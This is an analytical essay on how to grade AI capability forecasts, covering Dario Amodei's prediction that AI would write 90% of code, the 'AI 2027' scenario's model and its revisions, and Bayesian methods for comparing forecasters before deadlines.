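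Widely publicized predictions also tend to name early dates. Suppose 20 people forecast when AI will gain some ability, each naming a different year from 2025 to 2044, and it happens in 2027. Two forecasts were too early, one was right and 17 were too late. The two early forecasts probably got most of the headlines, so a list of famous predictions would suggest that people expect too much of AI. A survey of all 20 people would show that the median forecast was more than seven years too late.

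Other collections give still more answers.

| Collection | How it chose the forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions | Only predictions that failed or are still open | No hits possible |
| AI Forecast Ledger | The "loudest" predictions | 1 hit in 5 |
| State of AI Report | All of its own yearly predictions since 2018 | 33 hits in 69, with 13 partly right |
| Epoch AI | A survey about test scores in 2025 | Median forecasts mostly close |
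| Todd | His own forecasts and others he compared them with | Most groups too slow, though about half of his own forecasts held up |

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) can't be used to calculate a hit rate, but it is useful as a history of overconfidence. It includes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

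The State of AI Report publishes a fuller record, though its authors grade their own forecasts, as Kurzweil did. Its hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partly correct forecast counts as half a hit.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%. The result was 40.7%. The typical respondent expected AI to reach 40% a year before Todd expected it to reach 32%, so whether forecasters underestimated progress on FrontierMath depends on which forecasters are meant. The survey's respondents were also fairly close on most of the other tests, but they underestimated AI by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

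A critic called Metaculus's record on yes-or-no AI questions "near chance", based on a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that this score covered only a small subset of its questions, and that its crowd had scored 0.207 on all 64. The skill score relative to always forecasting 50% is 0.05 on the subset and 0.17 on the full set. Using every question is clearly better, although 50% is a weak baseline if most of the events didn't happen.

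An auditor can avoid cherry-picking forecasts by choosing a source, such as one survey or every dated prediction a company's leaders made in a given year, before looking at the results. The auditor should then score every forecast in it that has come due, and report how far and in which direction each one missed.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

The best-known miss on the Ledger's list is also the most disputed. On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about jobs during a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said we were "three to six months" from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months we "may be" in one where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and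 whether its design was secure.

The 90% forecast therefore came due on September 10, 2025, at the latest. The twelve-month forecast cannot be graded, because the forecaster said only that something "may" happen and would not be wrong if it didn't.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience, but the unqualified "the code" sounds like code in general. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that he expected AI to write 90% of "all the code produced". The article kept his "may", but a photo caption turned it into a definite forecast. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) also uses the broad reading, referring to claims about AI writing "most of the world's code".

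Amodei later used the narrower reading. In October 2025, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to settle the matter that month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The answer depends on what counts as code. Programmers usually count merged lines, meaning lines added to a codebase that colleagues use. By that measure, Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code across Anthropic and around 90% on a minority of teams. If the count also includes scripts that someone runs once and throws away, AI's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

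Redwood Research relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check the 50% figure. The post's author had also predicted that Amodei would be wrong. But Anthropic's later figures also suggest that he was. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the share was still in the 80s in May 2026, it is very unlikely to have reached 90% the previous September.

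Not all of Anthropic's figures are comparable. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* says that 70% to 90% of its code was "being written with Claude Code assistance", which could include code that a person wrote with some help. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% by mid-2026 if scripts and experimental code count. Picking the most favorable figure from each date could make the forecast look nearly right.

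There is less evidence about the relevant months for the industry as a whole. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognize AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the programming language Python. To create training examples, they had one AI model describe a human-written function in words and another write a new function from the description. They then applied the program to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By December 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the functions from US contributors and 12% of those from contributors in China.

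That measurement predates Amodei's forecast, so it can't show what happened by September 2025. News stories can make an old measurement look current. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited a study in *Science*, presumably the published version of the same research, as finding that AI "now" wrote about 29% of US Python functions. The article also mentions that in April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive put AI's share of the company's code at about 30%.

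None of these figures is from the right month, but Anthropic's share gives a rough upper limit because the company develops one of the leading AI coding tools and uses it heavily. If AI was writing only about half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025, the industry-wide share was almost certainly lower.

| Reading | Best evidence | Grade at September 10, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, more than 80% in May 2026 | Missed, probably by at least eight months |
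| Code written by programmers everywhere | About 30% at Microsoft in April 2025, and almost certainly below Anthropic's share that fall | Missed by a wide margin |

So the forecast failed under both readings, but by more under one than the other. It could pass only if "the code" included throwaway scripts, which doesn't fit well with what most listeners would have understood. Even under that reading, nobody has published a measurement from September 2025 to confirm it.

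Amodei gave no probability, but Redwood Research interprets his words as roughly a 65% chance within six months, so this one miss is not much evidence against his judgment. His later claim that the forecast was "absolutely true" is more worrying, because anyone who took his word would have scored the forecast as correct.

The case fits Todd's rule that company leaders' six-month forecasts take up to 18 months to come true, but only if the forecast was about Anthropic. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as he expected, ["plus or minus a year or two here and there"]. Patel had asked about the previous three years in general. An error of a year or two may be reasonable for a trend that long, but if a six-month forecast were allowed the same error, it would almost never count as wrong.

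Even if AI had written 90% of code, as forecast, it would have meant less than many people assumed. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that moving to 30% AI-written code raised the number of changes programmers submitted by only 2.4%, though they note that experiments have found larger effects.

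### The first year of "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development by 2027, and it includes many numbers that others can check. In February 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 18 months.

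The group graded its own predictions, and the result depends on how it averaged the grades. Its several averages across categories of predictions ranged from 58% to 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

Suppose one category has four predictions about test scores, each at 90% of the expected pace, and another has a single prediction at 30%. The average over the five predictions is 78%, but the average over the two categories is 60%. Averaging by category stops a large group of similar predictions from dominating the grade, but it gives a lot of weight to any prediction that is alone in its category.

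The group thought the category average was the better measure and put the lower figure in its headline. This is some evidence of its honesty, whereas Kurzweil resolved most of his doubtful cases in his own favor. But an outsider should still repeat the grading, because the group decided how to sort the predictions after it knew the results.

One of the scenario's measures, how much AI would speed up AI research, was also very uncertain because this speedup is hard to observe even inside a company. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said its estimate of the speedup for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, though it believed there had been significant progress during the year. The uncertainty about the starting level arguably made the grade too harsh. An auditor could report the result with and without this measure.

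Some of the numbers in "AI 2027" proved too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he examined, and says that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted. But he took that range from a later update by the AI Futures Project, so it isn't an independent check.

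It is also unclear what a perfect score would be. Todd points out that the scenario showed the authors' single most likely course of events, which was faster than their median forecast. They thought AI would probably progress more slowly than in the story, so a pace below 100% doesn't by itself show that their forecasts were wrong. To grade those forecasts, an auditor would need the probabilities the authors gave in April 2025 for each development happening by a given date.

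## Checking AI timeline forecasts that have not come due

Nobody can grade a forecast that AI will replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027 until such an AI exists or the date passes. Before then, an auditor can check what the forecast means, rerun the calculation behind it, track how the forecaster's views have changed, and consider how much weight to give a good record on shorter-term questions.

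### What would count as arrival

The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", forecasts several milestones:

- Automated Coder arrives when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the best human ones with no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

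Metaculus's long-running question on the first general AI requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on exam questions and programming problems. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The table applies these definitions to two imaginary worlds at the end of 2027. In World 1, AI runs the research at leading AI companies, but robots are clumsy and the best trial lawyers are still human. In World 2, one system passes all of Metaculus's tests, including the model car test, but AI companies still depend on human programmers and researchers.

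| Definition | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Met | Not met |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Met | Not met |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Not met | Not met |
| Metaculus's general AI | Not met | Met |
| AI Impacts' survey question | Not met | Not met |

Two people who give "advanced AI by 2027" a 60% and a 10% chance may agree about what will happen but define "advanced AI" differently. Small changes in wording can also change forecasts. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job.

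The AI Futures Project's wording also varies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes Top-Expert-Dominating AI once as automating all white-collar work and once as beating top experts at virtually all tasks. An AI could automate all white-collar work and still be unable to perform surgery, so it could meet the first description but not the second. An auditor should ask the forecasters which version they will be graded on.

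The Automated Coder milestone is also hard to check because no company is likely to have to choose between its engineers and its AI, so someone has to judge which it would keep. A survey could help. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2, an older model. The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If a company asked its programmers every year what they would give up to avoid losing AI altogether, the answers would show how close it was to the milestone.

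The November forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", while its authors urge companies to slow down. If companies follow that advice, nobody will be able to grade the forecast. If companies slow down only a little, the authors could blame a wrong forecast on the slowdown. The authors should state now how long a delay, at how many companies, would make the forecast no longer apply.

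Outsiders can sometimes clarify a vague forecast before it comes due. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposed a more precise definition, gave the event about a 6% chance, and asked Anthropic to make intermediate predictions.

### The model behind "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The model's code is public, and a computational physicist who writes as titotal reran it and described the results in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025).

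The simpler of the model's two methods uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. The method works like this:

1. Start in 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, doubling every 4.5 months.
2. Choose the time horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
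3. Choose how the horizon grows. Each forecaster gave about a 40% chance to steady doubling and about 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
4. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap enough.
5. Shorten the result, because better AI speeds up AI research.

The program repeats this many times with different values for the uncertain numbers, which gives a range of dates. The two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028.

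With superexponential growth, the time needed for n doublings, in months, is:

Time = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

At 167 working hours a month, 15 minutes must double ten times to reach Jurkovic's threshold and about 16 times to reach Lifland's. The table shows how long it takes to reach each threshold before steps 4 and 5.

| Growth | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold | An infinitely long horizon |
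|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |

titotal's main objection was the bottom right cell. Under superexponential growth, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user started the model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most common date was still mid-2026. Near the end of the curve, the horizon would grow from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, and titotal asked what could cause such a jump.

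The forecasters had set the 10% figure without an uncertainty range, though it is one of the most important numbers in the model. They argued that going from week-long to year-long tasks may take fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal doubted this, partly because AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

The adjustment for faster research conflicted with Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup, which was 3% to 30%. When titotal ran the adjustment backward, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022.

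METR's data had only 11 points, and many curves fit them about equally well. titotal drew six without endorsing any of them.

| Assumption about growth | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| "AI 2027" superexponential curve, with faster research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast doubling of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
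| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

The first two curves now look too fast, because in August 2026 the project team still expected the similar Automated Coder milestone to be at least several months away. The 2025 data could not have ruled those curves out.

The forecasters preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and then adds time for further obstacles. The write-up showed a curve through past RE-Bench scores that reached the best human score between early 2026 and early 2027. But titotal found that the simulation ignored the curve and used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called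 the write-up's account a falsehood, then apologized on learning that it did list those dates in a table.

titotal also found that a graph the authors had shared widely as the prediction of "AI 2027" didn't come from the model at all. Lifland then checked it against actual runs and agreed that it was not representative.

### The authors' replies

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They dropped one argument for superexponential growth and promised to fix the graph. Lifland conceded that the choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary" and that the forecast's many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust it. He had tried not to tune them to fit his beliefs, but thought he had probably done so to some extent.

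The AI 2027 forecasters did not accept that their model was bad. They argued that a forecaster has to estimate important factors even without good data, and that their model was still the best available. An updated version had medians of 2029 and 2030, but still gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. They said that someone who ruled out superexponential growth would still get more than 10%. A later post, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, said that the main correction would have made the median about nine months later.

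The critique showed that the data did not support a date as early as 2027, but not that 2027 was wrong. A defender of the project, in *The practical value of flawed models*, had also run the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to nearly zero because it looked suspicious. Anyone could do the same, which is a good reason to publish even a weak model.

### What rerunning an open model can establish

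An auditor can rerun an open model to find out whether the published dates follow from the stated assumptions, whether the description matches the code, and which assumptions matter most. Learning the same things about a closed model like Bueno de Mesquita's takes a much longer series of tests from outside.

The project has since replaced the model, and one of its newer methods is simple enough to check with a calculator. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate how much AI speeds up programmers, which they call coding uplift. An uplift of 2 means that programmers work twice as fast. The method assumes that the uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

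Months to arrival = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months from August 2026, which is May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
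| 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The arithmetic is right, but a rerun can't show which row to believe. That depends on how much faster programmers really work with AI.

The forecasters found it encouraging that their methods based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but the same people chose the inputs, and all three methods feed into the same larger model. The published forecasts also include the forecasters' own adjustments for anything the model leaves out, and an auditor can't rerun those.

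### The revision of November 2026

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. That median has since moved several times. The figures below come mostly from the AI Futures Project's updates, including *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

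| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | General AI | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | General AI | Around 2030 |
| January 2026 | General AI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
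| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The milestones changed over time, so an auditor shouldn't read the table as a single series. The last revision was still large. In August, Lifland's median for Automated Coder was January 2030. By November 10, he and his coauthors all expected Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027. They also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

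Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks on it, examining internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary of the report in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

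Lifland and his coauthors converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI (about 2^0.8). Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

The figure of 2 is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the tests, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold speedup, its share would be about 1.3-fold, which would have been much less surprising. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

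The project then extended several trends and got these dates for Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Runs of the August model that matched a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |
| Steady growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speedup that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

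The four methods give similar dates, but all of them rely heavily on evidence about one company. The earliest date, in February, is the weakest because it comes from the model's most extreme runs. Fewer than one in 25 runs had reached a 1.7-fold speedup by November. The model may need rebuilding, since it assigned such a low probability to what happened. The authors listed several possible reasons for the error without settling on one, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

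Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, also endorsed them in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Two weeks later, Tadepalli had doubts because METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but not in the computing power used for experiments. In one model, experimental computing power growing at twice its usual rate would speed up progress 1.24-fold on its own. Dividing the twofold speedup by 1.24 leaves a speedup of about 1.6-fold from AI and everything else.

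Tadepalli also distrusted the staff reports. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said AI made them as much as 12 times faster. He calculated that if the true figure were even 7, the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its AI. OpenAI researchers' answers imply a speedup of only about 1.3 times. That comparison is too harsh, though, because OpenAI asked about going back to GPT-5.2, which was already useful, not about having no AI.

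His best objection concerns the step from Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. METR's evidence is about AI speeding up AI research, and it doesn't show that an AI that excels at research will soon outdo experts in fields where data are hard to collect. Someone who already expected progress to stall at that step has learned little from the report. The project's forecast that research will be automated in 2027 is therefore better supported than its forecast for all expert work.

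### When revisions suggest bias

Changing a forecast after new evidence is good practice, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now.

Kokotajlo's median moved later three times and then earlier three times, leaving out November 2025, when it hardly changed. These moves don't show a steady bias toward early or late dates, but their order is weak evidence that he adjusts too slowly to new trends. If the order were random, three moves each way would fall into two unbroken runs only one time in ten. Lifland's median for general AI went back and forth more, from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 that July.

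A median date can also drift later even if the forecaster is unbiased. If someone gives an event a 10% chance in each year until it happens, the median is always about 6.6 years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without the event. An auditor should therefore track the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date, such as Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027.

That probability should fall a little when nothing surprising happens. Suppose a forecaster puts it at 25%, sees a 4% chance of a dramatic report next quarter, and would raise the probability to 60% after such a report. Without the report, it should drop to 23.5%:

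(0.25 − 0.04 × 0.60) ÷ 0.96 = 0.235

One quarter's drop is too small to notice, but the drops add up. A forecaster who raises the probability after every dramatic report and never lowers it in between is biased. Tadepalli calls people's reactions to the METR report "suspiciously asymmetric". An auditor could test for this bias by asking forecasters, before the next such report, how they would respond to a speedup of 1.2, 1.7 or 2.5.

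### From short to long horizons

People often place extra trust in long-term forecasts from forecasters with good records on short-term questions. There is little evidence that this trust is deserved, mainly because researchers have to wait so long for the outcomes.

Tetlock, Karvetski and two colleagues published the most direct study of long-range forecasting in 2023. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat nonspecialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. But both subjects change slowly, unlike AI, and the study did not compare good short-range forecasters with poor ones.

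Superforecasters and experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament have similar scores so far, so the results offer little help in deciding whose view of the following decades to trust.

A forecast's accuracy may depend more on its subject than on how far ahead it looks. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it apparently did so in September. They missed an event only a few months away, on a subject where Todd had found that most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Some experts don't think this shows a problem with the forecasters' methods.

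Kokotajlo has an unusual long-range record because he wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the scenario's technical predictions mostly held up. Kokotajlo predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves and then act as agents, and his estimate of the size of the largest training run of 2024 was close. His predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. Nardo argues that politics and economics will increasingly determine how AI develops, so a good record on technical predictions will count for less.

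This is one scenario by one person, and it is famous partly because so much of it came true. It is still better evidence about Kokotajlo's technical forecasts than a high score on election questions would be. It supports his views on what AI will be able to do more than his views on whether governments will slow AI's progress.

An auditor with a large record of forecasts can measure directly how skill declines as the horizon lengthens. The auditor groups the forecasts by horizon and calculates a skill score for each group, using a baseline from the same date as the forecasts. If the score falls from 0.4 at three months to 0.1 at two years, the forecaster probably has little skill at ten years. Each group needs a similar mix of questions, because a forecaster may predict elections at short range and technology at long range.

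### Comparing two forecasters before the deadline

Suppose forecaster A gives a 60% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive by the end of 2027, and forecaster B gives 10%. They agree on the definition and on who decides whether it has arrived.

If it arrives, the evidence favors A by 6 to 1, because A gave that outcome a 60% chance and B gave it 10%. If it doesn't, the evidence favors B by 2.25 to 1, because B gave that outcome 90% and A gave it 40%. These are likelihood ratios. Someone who trusted both forecasters equally beforehand should put the chance that A has the better view at 86% (6 ÷ 7) if it arrives and 31% (1 ÷ 3.25) if it doesn't.

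If nothing has arrived by January 1, 2028, the evidence is weaker, because A allowed for that too. The miss would count somewhat against A but would not discredit it.

To get evidence sooner, the auditor can ask both forecasters about earlier events. The questions and probabilities in this table are invented.

| Event | A | B | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By March 31, an outside evaluator finds that AI has at least doubled a leading company's pace of progress | 70% | 35% | A by 2 to 1 | B by 2.2 to 1 |
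| By June 30, the median programmer there would give up half the team before giving up AI | 80% | 50% | A by 1.6 to 1 | B by 2.5 to 1 |
| By September 30, AI plans and completes a three-month research project there without human direction | 60% | 20% | A by 3 to 1 | B by 2 to 1 |

If all three events happen, the auditor multiplies the ratios and finds at the end of September that the evidence favors A by 9.6 to 1. This is stronger evidence than the final outcome alone could have provided. If none happens, the evidence favors B by almost 11 to 1. If the first two happen and the third doesn't, the evidence favors A by only 1.6 to 1.

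The auditor can multiply the ratios only if each probability takes the earlier results into account. Once the first event happens, B should raise its probability for the second. Both forecasters should therefore update their probabilities before each deadline, including the last. If A is at 80% and B is at 50% by October, and the AI arrives in December, its arrival multiplies the ratio in A's favor by only 1.6.

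The questions should also be ones on which A and B disagree and whose outcomes are easy to measure, because uncertain measurements weaken the evidence. The project's August model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Suppose it had given exactly 4% and a rival had given 20%. If the speedup certainly happened, the evidence favors the rival by 5 to 1. But if a report like METR's would show such a speedup 80% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, the chance of that report is 12.8% under the model's forecast (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) and 24% under the rival's. The report then favors the rival by only about 1.9 to 1.

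Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Forecasters who want a fair test should name the evaluator and the method in advance, and include some outcomes that don't depend on estimates, such as a company's audited revenue.

The project's August forecasts for Automated Coder can serve as a real test, even though the authors have replaced them.

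| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's range is so wide that a late arrival could hardly prove him wrong in his lifetime, but comparing his forecast with Kokotajlo's will produce evidence much sooner. Lifland's forecast gave Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by the end of June 2027. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave it about 30%, estimated from the dates on either side. If it arrives by then, the evidence will favor Kokotajlo's forecast by about 3 to 1, and if it doesn't, the evidence will favor Lifland's by about 1.3 to 1.
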